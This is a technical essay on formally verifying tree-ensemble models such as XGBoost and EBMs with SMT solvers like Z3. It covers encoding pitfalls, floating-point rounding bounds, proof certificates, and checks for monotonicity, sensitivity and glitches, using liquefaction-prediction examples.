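A proof about the formula applies to the deployed model only if the two compute the same function. XGBoost's guide to exported models, *XGBoost from JSON*, contains an example in which a literal reading of the file gives the wrong result. The model has a single split and is trained on 18 records whose only feature is a date written as a number. The exported tree sends dates below 20180132 to a leaf with weight 0.514 and all others to a leaf with weight −0.327. Half of the records have the date 20180131, which should go to the first leaf according to the file. But XGBoost converts every input to a 32-bit floating-point number, which can represent only even integers at this size, so the date becomes 20180132 and goes to the second leaf.

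Even with the conversion corrected, every score is too high by 0.693. The guide's text describes the corrected results as equal, but the output printed beside it marks all 18 comparisons as false. The missing amount matches the base score, which the exported trees do not contain. The base score is the log-odds of 6 positive records in 18, $\ln\frac{6}{12}\approx-0.693$.

XGBoost's *Intercept* explains that versions since 2.0 estimate the base score from the training labels unless the user sets it. For a classifier, the library reports the base score as a probability, so the formula needs its log-odds. The saved model includes the training objective because it determines how XGBoost transforms the base score. A base score estimated from the Christchurch data would be about 0.42 and would contribute about −0.3. Leaving it out would raise every score by about 0.3, and adding 0.42 itself would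 raise every score by about 0.7. Either mistake could produce false counterexamples to rule A. If most sites in a dataset had spread, leaving out the base score would instead lower the scores and could produce a false proof. The published formulas of Einziger, Ahmad and Devos and their colleagues all define the output as the sum of the trees alone, so applying them to XGBoost requires adding the constant. If the user supplies a separate offset for each input, called a base margin, it replaces the base score in the formula.

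An encoder can also send a value equal to the threshold down the wrong branch. According to XGBoost's *Categorical Data*, a numeric split tests whether the value is strictly less than the threshold. In the toy ensemble, a site exactly 1 km from a free face therefore gets −0.3. An encoder that wrote $\ell\le 1$ instead of $\ell<1$ would give it 0.2. The difference affects only sites exactly on a threshold, but a rule for every input includes those sites, and a solver can choose them.

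XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that training determines which branch an input takes when the feature is missing, and the exported file records this branch for every split. A formula over real variables leaves this information out because its variables always have a value, so a proof covers only complete inputs. To cover missing values, one can add a Boolean variable $m_j$ that is true when feature $j$ is missing. The condition at a split becomes $m_j\lor x_j<\theta$ if missing values go to the yes-child, and $\neg m_j\land x_j<\theta$ if they go to the no-child.

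Storing data in a sparse matrix can turn real zeros into missing values. The matrix leaves out zeros to save space, and XGBoost's trees treat the omitted entries as missing. In the Christchurch data, a distance of zero means the site is at the free face. If the toy tree sent missing distances to its no-child, its contribution for this site would be −0.3 with a sparse matrix, instead of the correct 0.2.

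Some features, such as soil type, are categorical. A categorical split in XGBoost tests whether the value equals one category or belongs to a set of them. The encoder has to write this test as one equality or several joined by "or", and restrict the variable to valid codes. If preprocessing has replaced the category with one yes/no column per soil type, the formula needs a constraint that exactly one column is true. Devos and colleagues include such constraints because the solver could otherwise return a site with two soil types, or none.

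The codes often come from outside the model. In an R example from XGBoost's documentation, the training data contain categories a, b and c, numbered 1 to 3. New data with only a and c are numbered 1 and 2, so the model treats c as b. Since version 3.1, the Python interface can store the numbering when the inputs are data frames. The same difficulty arises with any other preparation of the data, such as a change of units or a logarithm, because the solver proves a rule about the numbers that enter the trees. To prove the rule for the original measurements, the engineer has to include the preparation in the formula or convert the thresholds in the rule. Converting them is easy for a logarithm, because $\ln x<\theta$ is equivalent to $x<e^{\theta}$.

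### Rounding

Kumar converts the thresholds and leaf weights in the exported file to 32-bit numbers before passing them to the solver, because the decimal text only approximates the values XGBoost uses. The 32-bit number closest to 0.42, for example, is about 0.419999987. The conversion isn't enough for a proof, though, because the solver adds the weights exactly, while XGBoost rounds to 32 bits after every addition. If the exact score is −0.000001, XGBoost may compute a small positive number and predict spreading, even though the solver has proved that the score is never above zero.

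A standard bound limits the discrepancy. Each floating-point addition returns the exact result multiplied by $1+\eta$, where $|\eta|$ is at most $u=2^{-24}\approx 5.96\times10^{-8}$ for 32-bit numbers. Adding a base score and $T$ leaf weights takes $T$ additions, and no term passes through more than $T$ of them. Rounding therefore multiplies each term by at most $(1+u)^T$ and at least $(1-u)^T$. If $\hat f$ is the score that XGBoost computes, it follows that

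$$|\hat f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x})|\ \le\ \frac{Tu}{1-Tu}\Big(|\beta_0|+\sum_{t=1}^{T}|h_t(\mathbf{x})|\Big).$$

For 100 trees, the fraction is about $5.96\times10^{-6}$. If the absolute values in the bracket add up to 10, the computed score can be off by at most about $6\times10^{-5}$. Using the largest absolute leaf weight in each tree makes the bound valid for every input. The bound also holds for any order of addition, which is useful because XGBoost's documentation lists varying summation order as one cause of slightly different results between runs. It assumes that $\beta_0$ in the formula is the 32-bit number the library adds, not the exact logarithm.

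The remedy is to prove the rule with a margin. Let $\varepsilon$ be the bound, and replace the query for rule A by

$$\mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{X}\ \land\ g>5\ \land\ f(\mathbf{x})>-\varepsilon.$$

If the solver returns unsat, the exact score is at most $-\varepsilon$ wherever the premise holds, so the computed score is at most zero. If it returns an input with a score above $\varepsilon$, the real model breaks the rule there. If the score is between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, someone must run the model on that input to find out whether it breaks the rule. The margin has little practical effect, since a change of $6\times10^{-5}$ in a score near zero changes the probability by about 0.0015 percentage points.

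The premise needs a similar adjustment because XGBoost rounds its inputs. A groundwater depth of 5.00000001 m satisfies $g>5$ but is rounded to exactly 5 m, which the proof does not cover. Changing the premise to $g\ge 5$ includes this case.

A margin doesn't work for rule B, which allows the score to stay the same as PGA rises. Two inputs in one cell have equal scores, so a required minimum rise would fail for them. An exact proof of rule B still guarantees that the computed score never falls by more than $2\varepsilon$.

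Kumar uses no margin, but this hardly affects his results. The smallest score among the seven counterexamples in his groundwater test is 0.045, about 750 times the bound worked out above. His proofs of rules with a fixed score limit concern an EBM, and the EBM encoding matched the library's predictions to within $10^{-12}$. This is much closer than 32-bit addition would allow, which implies that the library adds 64-bit numbers. For an intercept and ten functions whose absolute values add up to 10, the 64-bit bound is about $10^{-14}$.

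Pseudo-Boolean solvers introduce a separate rounding error because they need whole-number weights. Ahmad and colleagues multiply each leaf weight by a precision factor $\alpha$ and round in the direction that makes the query easier to satisfy. When they search for a high score, they round the weights up and the limit down. If even the easier query has no solution, neither has the original, so an unsat answer is safe. A sat answer is less certain. For $T$ trees and a required score of $\delta$, they guarantee only that the true score is at least

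$$\delta-\frac{T+1}{\alpha}.$$

In the toy ensemble, sites where groundwater is deeper than 5 m score at most 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so none reaches 0.3. With $\alpha=10$, the weight 0.05 becomes 0.5 and rounds up to 1, while 0.2 becomes 2. Their sum of 3 meets the scaled limit of 3, so the solver returns a false counterexample. With $\alpha=100$, the sum is 25 and the limit is 30, so the solver correctly returns unsat.

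In their experiments, Ahmad and colleagues set $\alpha$ to ten times the number of trees. For 100 trees, a returned score can then fall short of the limit by up to 0.101, so an input that should reach a probability of 65% might reach only 62.7%. They also show that a sufficiently large $\alpha$ removes all false counterexamples, because an ensemble has only finitely many possible scores. This guarantee concerns exact leaf weights and does not cover XGBoost's 32-bit additions. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the limit before scaling it covers both.

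### Checking the translation

Kumar ran every counterexample through the real XGBoost model and reports that its scores matched the formula's to machine precision. This test would expose a missing base score, a swapped branch or a misread threshold if the mistake affects the input being tested. Each input reaches only one leaf per tree, or 100 of the model's 2,380 leaves.

An unsat answer provides no input to run through the ensemble, so the same test is impossible where an encoding error would do the most harm. Suppose the encoder misread the weight 0.2 in the toy ensemble as −0.2. The highest score for deep groundwater would fall from 0.25 to −0.15, and the solver would report that it had proved a rule the model breaks.

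Comparing the outputs of the formula and the model on ordinary inputs can catch such errors before any query is run. Kumar did this for the EBM with 20 test samples. That is enough to reveal a wrong intercept or mixed-up features, but each sample uses only one bin per single-feature function, so the samples covered at most 80 of the 4,043 bins. A stronger test would use inputs that together reach every leaf or table entry, plus inputs that lie exactly on the thresholds. For Kumar's XGBoost model, reaching every leaf would take at least 24 inputs, because each input reaches one leaf per tree and the trees have almost 24 leaves on average. It would take at most 2,380 inputs, one per leaf. The threshold inputs would be additional. Comparing the trees one at a time is safer than comparing only their sum, because two errors can cancel in the sum.

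## How the solver finds a counterexample or proves there is none

Kumar uses Z3, a free SMT solver from Microsoft Research that de Moura and Bjørner introduced in *Z3* (2008). An SMT solver combines a search over yes/no choices with a procedure for linear arithmetic. The search picks which comparisons in the formula are true, and the arithmetic procedure checks whether any numbers fit that choice. Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues call this design the lazy approach in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2021). The eager approach instead translates all the arithmetic into yes/no variables before the search starts.

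### Guessing, checking and learning

The solver first rewrites the formula as a list of clauses. A clause joins several alternatives with "or", and at least one of them must be true. It replaces each tree's if-then-else term with a variable for the tree's output, again $w_1$ for the larger toy tree and $w_2$ for the smaller one. Four clauses then describe everything the trees can do when groundwater is at least 2.5 m deep:

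$$\begin{aligned}
&g<2.5\ \lor\ p\ge 0.42\ \lor\ w_1=-0.1\\
&g<2.5\ \lor\ p<0.42\ \lor\ w_1=0.05\\
&\ell\ge 1\ \lor\ w_2=0.2\\
&\ell<1\ \lor\ w_2=-0.3
\end{aligned}$$

The Boolean search treats each comparison as a variable without numerical meaning. It could make both $g>5$ and $g<2.5$ true, and only the arithmetic procedure can detect that no depth satisfies both. The solver repeats four steps:

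1. If all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, make the last one true.
2. Pass the comparisons chosen so far to the arithmetic procedure. If no numbers satisfy them all, the procedure returns a conflict set, a group of comparisons that cannot be true together.
3. After a conflict, add a clause that forbids this group. Then undo guesses until the new clause forces a different choice.
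4. If there is no conflict and some comparison is still undecided, guess whether it is true and go back to step 1.

The search ends with sat when the choices satisfy every clause and the arithmetic procedure finds matching numbers. It ends with unsat when a conflict doesn't depend on any guess.

Solvers differ in how often they carry out step 2. In the simplest version that Barrett and colleagues describe, the search decides every comparison before it calls the arithmetic procedure, and starts again from scratch after each conflict. Checking unfinished guesses can greatly shorten the search, because a conflict among the first few choices rules out every way of completing them. But a check that finds no conflict takes time and gains little.

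### Checking a guess with simplex

The arithmetic procedure is a variant of simplex, a classic method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Dutertre and de Moura, in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (2006), adapted it to a search that constantly adds and withdraws guesses. With a limit of one hour per problem, their prototype left 62 of 1,343 benchmark problems unsolved, while their earlier solver, Yices, left 229. According to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, nearly every leading SMT solver, including Z3, came to use this algorithm for linear arithmetic. Bjørner and Nachmanson describe Z3's newer arithmetic solver in *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*.

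Dutertre and de Moura's procedure gives every sum in the formula its own variable. For the toy ensemble, this adds the equation $\sigma=w_1+w_2$, and the condition that the score is positive becomes $\sigma>0$. The problem then consists of equations that never change and upper and lower bounds on single variables. A guess only tightens bounds, so the solver can undo it by restoring the old bounds, which takes little computation.

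The procedure keeps a trial value for every variable such that the values satisfy the equations. If the trial value of $\sigma$ is below its lower bound, the procedure looks for a variable in the equation for $\sigma$ that can still move in the direction that raises $\sigma$. If it finds one, it rearranges the equations so that $\sigma$ can be set to its bound, and moves on to the next violated bound. If every variable in the equation is already at the bound that blocks an increase, there is no solution. Choosing variables in a fixed order guarantees that the procedure terminates.

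Suppose the search has arrived at $w_1=0.05$ and $w_2=-0.3$. Their sum is −0.25, but $\sigma$ must be above zero, and neither output can increase. The conflict set is

$$w_1\le 0.05,\qquad w_2\le -0.3,\qquad w_1+w_2>0.$$

The conflict set contains only the upper bound from each equation, because the lower bounds play no part in the contradiction. It is minimal, meaning that any two of the three conditions can be true together. Smaller conflict sets produce clauses that exclude more cases. Dutertre and de Moura saw dramatic speed-ups in two earlier solvers that used minimal conflict sets, compared with a predecessor that did not.

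The procedure replaces a strict inequality such as $g>5$ with $g\ge 5+\delta$, where $\delta$ stands for an arbitrarily small positive number, and chooses a value for $\delta$ at the end. It often moves a variable exactly to its bound, so a counterexample can lie just past a threshold even if the violation extends much further. This may be why Kumar's counterexamples include groundwater depths of 5.001 m and 5.014 m, a distance of 2.501 km and a PGA of exactly 0.33 g, the lowest value in the domain. His XGBoost model also breaks rule A at a depth of 5.65 m, so that violation is not confined to depths just past the threshold.

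### A sat answer, step by step

Rule A for the toy ensemble asks for a site with $g>5$ and $w_1+w_2>0$. One possible search goes as follows:

1. The condition $g>5$ makes $g<2.5$ false. This requires no guess.
2. The solver guesses that the free face is at least 1 km away. The last of the four clauses then forces $w_2=-0.3$.
3. It guesses that PGA is at least 0.42 g, which forces $w_1=0.05$.
4. Simplex finds the conflict above, and the solver adds a clause stating that the three conditions in the conflict set cannot all be true.
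5. The solver withdraws its guess about PGA. Since $w_2=-0.3$ still holds, the new clause requires $w_1>0.05$. But with deep groundwater, the larger tree can only output −0.1 or 0.05, so no value of PGA works. The guess about distance must be wrong.
6. The free face is therefore nearer than 1 km, which forces $w_2=0.2$. The solver again guesses that PGA is at least 0.42 g, so $w_1=0.05$ and the score is 0.25. Simplex finds matching numbers, and the answer is sat.

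If the solver had guessed a PGA below 0.42 g in the last step, the score would have been −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.10. Those inputs would also be a valid counterexample, so the order of the guesses can determine which counterexample the solver returns.

### An unsat answer and its proof

If the rule is restricted to sites more than 2.5 km from a free face, the query gains the condition $\ell>2.5$, which makes $\ell<1$ false. The output $w_2=-0.3$ now follows from the query instead of from a guess. The solver guesses that PGA is at least 0.42 g and reaches the same conflict as before. The new clause again requires $w_1>0.05$, which neither leaf satisfies. This time the solver has no guess about distance to withdraw, so it returns unsat.

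The argument fits in eight lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $g>5$ | premise of rule A |
| 2 | $\ell>2.5$ | added condition |
| 3 | $w_1+w_2>0$ | negated conclusion |
| 4 | $w_2=-0.3$ | line 2 and the smaller tree |
| 5 | $w_1=-0.1$ or $w_1=0.05$ | line 1 and the larger tree |
| 6 | $w_1\le 0.05$ | line 5 |
| 7 | $w_1+w_2\le -0.25$ | lines 4 and 6 |
| 8 | contradiction | lines 3 and 7 |

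The proof uses neither slope nor the bounds of the input domain. The restricted rule therefore holds for the toy ensemble even outside that domain, for example at a PGA of 0.8 g. Proofs about larger models may well depend on the bounds.

### How this differs from enumeration

Each choice the solver makes is about a comparison, such as whether PGA is below 0.42 g, so it covers infinitely many inputs rather than a single input. Line 6 of the proof, for example, covers every groundwater depth above 5 m and every PGA. When the solver tried the leaf of the larger tree with weight 0.05, the conflict also eliminated the leaf with weight −0.1, because that leaf makes the sum even lower. If the solver had tried −0.1 first, it would have learned only that $w_1$ must exceed −0.1, and would have needed a second conflict to exclude 0.05.

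The main obstacle in a large ensemble is the number of leaf combinations. Kumar's main model has 100 trees with almost 24 leaves each. If the trees were independent, there could be about 10¹³⁸ ways to choose one leaf from each. Most of these combinations contradict themselves, for example by requiring groundwater to be both shallow and deep, so at most about 10¹¹ remain, one for each cell. Once the solver has decided which side of one threshold a value falls on, it can settle many other thresholds by comparison.

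How many combinations of leaves the solver has to examine depends on how early conflicts appear. Suppose each of 100 trees can add at most 0.02 to the score, and the leaves chosen in 30 of them add up to −1.5. The other 70 trees can add at most 1.4, so the score cannot be positive. One learned clause then excludes every combination that contains those 30 leaves. If the leaves chosen in the first 30 trees add up to only −0.5, the solver must fix many more trees before it reaches a conflict. In the worst case, the highest possible score is barely below zero. Each conflict may then involve nearly every tree and exclude only a few combinations, so the solver comes close to enumerating all of them.

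The early conflict in this example also requires an upper limit on $w_t$ for each tree $t$ whose leaf is still undecided. The clauses alone don't provide one, so until the search selects a leaf of tree $t$, simplex can give $w_t$ any value, such as 1,000. An encoder can add the condition that $w_t$ is at most the largest leaf weight in the tree. This condition is true for every input, so it cannot change the answer. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar technique, static learning, which adds obviously true clauses before the search to shorten it.

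### What each answer establishes

A sat answer shows that the rule fails for at least one input, but not how many. Kumar overstates this once, writing that verification proves that "any input with GWD > 5 m violates Specification A" (GWD is groundwater depth). That does not follow, because the toy ensemble breaks rule A but still gives a negative score to every site with deep groundwater and a free face at 1 km or more.

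To look for a second counterexample, one can add a condition that excludes the whole cell containing the first and run the solver again. If the condition excludes only the first point, the solver can return a neighbouring point with the same score, such as a site with groundwater at 5.501 m instead of 5.5 m.

If the encoding is correct, an unsat answer proves that the rule holds for every input that satisfies the premise and the domain bounds. It proves only that rule. The proof above does not show what the toy ensemble predicts for deep groundwater near a river, where the ensemble breaks rule A.

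A timeout or the answer "unknown" does not show whether the rule holds. The procedure always terminates in principle on quantifier-free formulas in linear real arithmetic, but it can take longer than the user is willing to wait. When the time limit is reached, the solver may have excluded almost every leaf combination, and a violation may still be in one of those that remain. Kumar's query for rule C on the unconstrained EBM ran for 1,331 seconds before it returned a counterexample. A 20-minute limit would have stopped it 131 seconds too early, and an engineer who treated the lack of a counterexample as a pass would have approved a faulty model. A script should report a proof only when the solver returns unsat.

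### Solver bugs and checkable proofs

Like an encoding error, a solver bug does the most harm when it leads to a false unsat, because an unsat result gives no counterexample to check by running the ensemble. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, notes that Z3 has a record of dozens of soundness bugs (defects that can lead to wrong answers). He also found defects in four solvers, including Z3, that made them wrongly return unsat. Slides from the Topos Institute (2023) report that solvers disagree every year at SMT-COMP, the field's competition.

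Running a second solver on the same formula is a simple precaution, and Kumar notes that his method works with any solver for this kind of arithmetic. Agreement is reassuring, though both solvers could be wrong. Kumar's fully constrained EBM, for which the solver proved rules C and D, may allow an even simpler check because it has monotone constraints on all four features. If these constraints hold for the whole score, running the model at one extreme site would confirm both proofs. That site has groundwater at 0.37 m, a slope of 10.5%, a free face just over 2.5 km away and a PGA just under 0.35 g.

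A more general safeguard is a proof certificate, a record of the solver's reasoning that a separate program can check. *Proofs in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* describes the usual structure. The proof starts from clauses of the input formula and from theory lemmas, which are clauses that arithmetic alone makes true, and combines them by Boolean steps until it reaches a contradiction. The clause learned from the conflict in the toy example is a theory lemma. To justify it, a certificate can list one multiplier for each inequality, known as Farkas coefficients. Here all three multipliers are 1:

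$$\begin{aligned}
w_1&\le 0.05\\
w_2&\le -0.3\\
-w_1-w_2&<0\\[2pt]
\hline
0&<-0.25
\end{aligned}$$

The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the last line is false. It does not repeat the search, so it can be much smaller than the solver. One checker, Carcara, has about 12,000 lines of code, according to the Topos Institute's slides.

The solver cvc5 has the better support for certificates. It can write them in its own format, which a checker called Ethos reads. According to cvc5's *Proof format: Cooperating Proof Calculus*, the checker does not yet support every rule. cvc5 prints an unsupported step as a "trust step", a claim without justification, and Ethos then returns "incomplete" instead of "correct", the only result that confirms the whole proof. cvc5 can also write certificates in the Alethe format. According to cvc5's *Proof format: Alethe*, these cover linear arithmetic,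 and the checker Carcara and the proof assistants Isabelle and Coq can check them.

A proof assistant offers stronger assurance because a small kernel checks every step. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds cvc5's proofs inside the proof assistant Lean. It supports about 200 of more than 662 proof rules. One of the supported rules adds upper bounds, which is the step from lines 4 and 6 to line 7 in the toy proof. Lean-SMT leaves any step it cannot rebuild for the user to prove. Mohamed and colleagues report that checking usually takes less than ten times as long as with unverified checkers.

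Z3 can output proofs too, but they are hard to check independently because their steps are coarse and the format has little documentation. Philipp therefore modified Z3 to write more detailed certificates with Farkas coefficients, and built two formally verified checkers for them. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries in his evaluation. Those queries came from verifying Rust programs, so they do not show how large a certificate would be for an ensemble with thousands of leaves. The released version of Z3 does not include his changes.

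Kumar reports no certificates, so his unsat answers depend on Z3 being correct. His formulas use only linear arithmetic, so cvc5 could in principle solve them again and produce certificates. A certificate would still not protect against a misread leaf weight, because it doesn't show that the formula matches the trained model. The checker must also confirm that the proof starts from the formula the solver was given. Philipp found one solver whose proofs were valid but refuted a different problem from the one it had received. He also found soundness defects in three checkers.

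## Rules that compare two inputs

Rule B compares a site's scores under weaker and stronger shaking, and one copy of the model gives the solver only one score. The negated rule therefore contains the trees twice:

$$\exists\, g,\ell,s,p,p':\quad (g,\ell,s,p)\in\mathcal{X}\ \land\ (g,\ell,s,p')\in\mathcal{X}\ \land\ p\le p'\ \land\ f(g,\ell,s,p)>f(g,\ell,s,p').$$

The two copies share every variable except PGA, so a counterexample is one site under two levels of shaking. Kumar found a counterexample for the unconstrained XGBoost model within a second. In it, the score falls by 0.15 as PGA rises from 0.42 g to 0.52 g. A fall this size lowers the probability by at most 3.7 percentage points, so a model can break rule B without changing its prediction for the site.

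In the toy ensemble, the smaller tree tests only distance, so it contributes the same amount to both scores, and the last condition simplifies to $h_1(g,p)>h_1(g,p')$. The larger tree's output never falls as PGA rises, so the answer is unsat. In any ensemble, an encoder can leave out the trees that never split on PGA.

The rule makes sense only when the other features are equal. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) calls this version weak monotonicity. Strong monotonicity lets the other features differ, so a site 3 km from the river at 0.57 g would have to score at least as high as a river bank at 0.33 g. All sites with the same PGA would also have to get the same score, because each shakes at least as hard as the others.

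One copy of a neural network can be enough to prove that its output never falls as a feature rises. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) finds the smallest value of the network's derivative with respect to that feature over the domain. If that value is not negative, the rule holds. A tree ensemble's derivative is zero inside every cell and its output jumps at the boundaries, so the derivative doesn't show whether the jumps go up or down.

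### Checking one tree at a time

The two-copy proof of rule B for the monotone-constrained XGBoost model took 480 s. Kumar also checked each of the model's 100 trees separately, and every query returned unsat, in a total of 0.6 s.

The separate checks are sufficient because a sum of monotone trees is monotone. Take two inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ that differ only in PGA, with $p\le p'$. If no tree's output falls, then $h_t(\mathbf{x}')-h_t(\mathbf{x})\ge 0$ for every tree $t$. The constant $\beta_0$ cancels, so

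$$f(\mathbf{x}')-f(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[h_t(\mathbf{x}')-h_t(\mathbf{x})\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

The checks are fast because they never combine leaves from different trees. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, or 496 pairs of leaves, so 100 trees have fewer than 50,000 such pairs. A short script could compare them without a solver. For each pair in which the same groundwater depth, distance and slope can lead to both leaves, it would check that the leaf for stronger shaking has at least as high a weight.

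An ensemble can satisfy rule B even if one of its trees violates it. Suppose one tree steps from 0 to −0.1 at 0.4 g, and another steps from 0 to 0.3 at the same PGA. Their sum steps from 0 to 0.2, so it never decreases. The per-tree check can therefore prove rule B, but a sat answer for a single tree does not disprove it for the ensemble. An unconstrained model needs the two-copy query.

One tree can offset another's decrease only at a shared threshold. If the second tree stepped at 0.38 g instead, the sum would rise from 0 to 0.3 and then fall to 0.2, which breaks the rule. For a fixed site, the score changes only at PGA thresholds, and at each threshold only the trees that split there can change. Rule B therefore holds if and only if the combined change of those trees is never negative at any threshold in the domain. A smaller two-copy query for each threshold, with only the trees that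 split there, can check this exactly, and a sat answer is a real violation.

Kumar applies the same decomposition to EBMs, one term at a time, and proves rule B for the constrained versions. For the unconstrained EBM, he reports a violation because the curve for PGA has 272 non-monotone segments. These segments alone don't refute the rule, because interactions between PGA and the other features could cancel the decreases. However, he also plots the full prediction for a site with groundwater at 1.5 m, a free face at 0.5 km and a slope of 2%, and the probability falls as PGA rises, so his conclusion is right.

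A simple test can check an EBM exactly. For each step between neighbouring PGA bins, it adds the change in the PGA curve to the smallest change in each of the three interaction tables that involve PGA. The rule holds if and only if no total is negative, because groundwater depth, distance and slope can each take their worst value independently.

### What the proof adds after constrained training

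XGBoost enforces a monotone constraint while it builds each tree, so every tree should already be monotone. The per-tree proof therefore only checks the implementation, and would reveal a constraint with the wrong sign or on the wrong column, or a bug in the training library. Devos and colleagues similarly confirmed that XGBoost models trained on a synthetic dataset from the library's documentation were monotone. Kumar describes his per-tree and two-copy proofs as independent, but both rely on the same translation of the trees, so a misread leaf weight could invalidate both.

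A constraint can also guarantee less than it appears to when some features are calculated from others. In *DISSOLVR*, Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) use boosted trees with monotone constraints to predict how well a substance dissolves. They assume that dissolving absorbs heat, so solubility should rise with temperature. Their model for multiple solvents includes temperature $T$ as $T$, $1/T$ and $T/T_m$, where $T_m$ is the estimated melting point. The constraints prevent the prediction from falling as $T$ or $T/T_m$ rises, and from rising as $1/T$ rises.

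Heating a real solution changes all three features at once. This is not a problem, because the same change can be made one feature at a time, and no step lowers the prediction. But the model also has 24 features that describe how the substance and the solvent interact, and each contains a factor of $1/T$. Ramani and colleagues list no constraint on these features, and their proof holds them fixed while the temperature changes, so it does not establish that predicted solubility rises when a solution is heated. A two-copy query for that rule would have to change every temperature-dependent feature together. The query can remain linear, because a split such as $c/T<\theta$ is equivalent to $c<\theta T$ for positive temperatures.

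### Sensitivity to chosen features

Ahmad and colleagues call a model sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can get opposite labels. Unlike Rule B, this definition does not need an expected direction. Their query with probability limits of $0.5+\pi$ and $0.5-\pi$ is stricter because the model must be confident about both labels. Checking sensitivity is hard in the worst case, even for one feature.

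Their example has two trees and three features. One tree contributes 0.1 to the output for each of the four inputs below, so the differences in output come from the other tree.

| Input | Changed feature | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 14) | first | 10.1 | above 99.99% |
| (8, 4, 14) | first | −9.9 | below 0.01% |
| (6, 2, 14) | third | −1.1 | 25% |
| (6, 2, 17) | third | 0.7 | 67% |

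In both pairs, the two inputs have opposite labels, but only the first pair goes from near certainty of one label to near certainty of the other. Ahmad and colleagues introduce the gap $\pi$ to separate such cases. Their usual value of 0.15 is too small to exclude the second pair, because 25% and 67% both lie outside the range from 35% to 65%. A gap of 0.17 would exclude it.

Sensitivity and monotonicity use the same two copies, but neither implies the other. The toy ensemble satisfies rule B and is sensitive to PGA. With shallow groundwater and a distant free face, its score rises from 0.00 to 0.20 at 0.42 g, which changes the prediction to spreading. This is desirable because a model whose predictions never changed with shaking would be a poor model of earthquakes. Conversely, a score that falls from 1.0 to 0.85 breaks rule B without changing the label. An engineer who wants only the serious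 violations of rule B can combine the two queries and search for a site where the model confidently predicts spreading at one PGA and confidently predicts no spreading at a higher PGA.

Local robustness, the property that VeriGB checks, starts from a given input instead:

| Property | Inputs the solver chooses | Allowed difference | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | two | one feature, by any amount | the score moves in the wrong direction |
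| Sensitivity | two | chosen features, by any amount | opposite labels |
| Local robustness | one, near a given input | all features, by a small amount | opposite labels |

Sensitivity is common in trained models. Ahmad and colleagues found that, with a gap of 0.15, a breast-cancer model was sensitive to 4 of its 11 features, and a version trained for robustness was sensitive to 2. A larger model was sensitive to each of its 23 features. These results do not show how much of the input space is affected. To measure this, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, divide the input space into regions and count those where a sensitive pair exists.

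### Glitches

Any useful classifier gives some pairs of similar inputs different labels, because they lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, therefore look for a more specific fault, in which the output drops and recovers, or jumps and falls back, as one feature rises slightly. Let $\mathbf{x}^-$, $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}^+$ be three inputs with increasing values of feature $i$ and equal values of all others. They form an $\alpha$-glitch if $f(\mathbf{x})$ is below both of the outer outputs or above both, and

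$$\frac{\min\big(|f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}^-)|,\ |f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}^+)|\big)}{x_i^+-x_i^-}\ \ge\ \alpha.$$

The magnitude of a glitch is the largest $\alpha$ for which this holds. If a site scored 0.5 at 0.45 g, 0.1 at 0.46 g and 0.4 at 0.47 g, the smaller jump would be 0.3 and the inputs would span 0.02 g, so the magnitude would be 0.3/0.02 = 15.

A monotone model has no glitches, but a model without glitches can still break rule B, for example if its score falls steadily as PGA rises. Monotonicity is the better rule to check when physics fixes the direction of a feature's effect, as it does for PGA. A glitch search is more useful when the direction is unknown or the true effect peaks at some middle value.

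A tree ensemble can have a glitch only if it has two thresholds on the same feature, one on each side of the middle input. A single tree that splits twice on the feature can produce a glitch, although Chandra and colleagues state that the two thresholds must belong to different trees.

Their tool, Vikriti, uses three copies of the ensemble to search for glitches. *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) also uses three copies to look for low–high–low and high–low–high patterns when the direction of an effect is not fixed in advance. Vikriti can write its query for an SMT solver or as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Chandra and colleagues recommend the MILP version, which was faster. Either version can search one feature or all features for a glitch above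 a given magnitude, and the MILP version can also look for the largest glitch.

The encoding is narrower than the definition because it requires the middle input to have the opposite label from the outer two. If the search finds nothing, the model may still have reversals that leave the label unchanged.

Chandra and colleagues ran the search on 15 models with 4 to 1,000 trees. With $\alpha=0.001$, every model had a glitch in at least one feature, and a bankruptcy model had one in each of its 16 features. But this limit hardly tests for abruptness, because they scale real-valued features to between 0 and 1. The distance in the formula is therefore at most 1, and any two jumps of at least 0.001 qualify however far apart the inputs are. The result shows that labels often switch back and forth as one feature rises, but not that they do so within a small neighbourhood.

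A separate experiment did restrict the distance. Chandra and colleagues searched near 2,200 test points for one model and found 258 violations of local robustness and 34 glitches. In 35 of the 258 violations, training points with both labels lay nearby, so a decision boundary there is expected. In 137, the nearby training points all had the same label, and the other 86 had too few training points nearby to tell. For a model of handwritten digits, the same search found 2,352 robustness violations and no glitches.

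They also checked 10,000 sampled points per model for violations of monotonicity and found them at 0.6% to 35% of the points. They used sampling because they knew of no tool that automatically checks tree ensembles for monotonicity, although the system of Devos and colleagues had done so in 2020.

The most detailed case from Chandra and colleagues is a model that estimates the probability that a breast tumour is malignant. One feature measures concave points in the outlines of cells, and higher values usually indicate cancer. As this feature rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, the predicted probability falls from 80% to 29% and then rises to 71%. Three oncologists independently confirmed this as an anomaly. However, the input that Chandra and colleagues list has a value of −0.6 for the standard error of the cell radius. A standard error cannot be negative, so no patient could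 have those measurements. The model does behave erratically at that point, but a bounded input domain like Kumar's would have excluded it.

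## What can be decided in principle, and how hard it is

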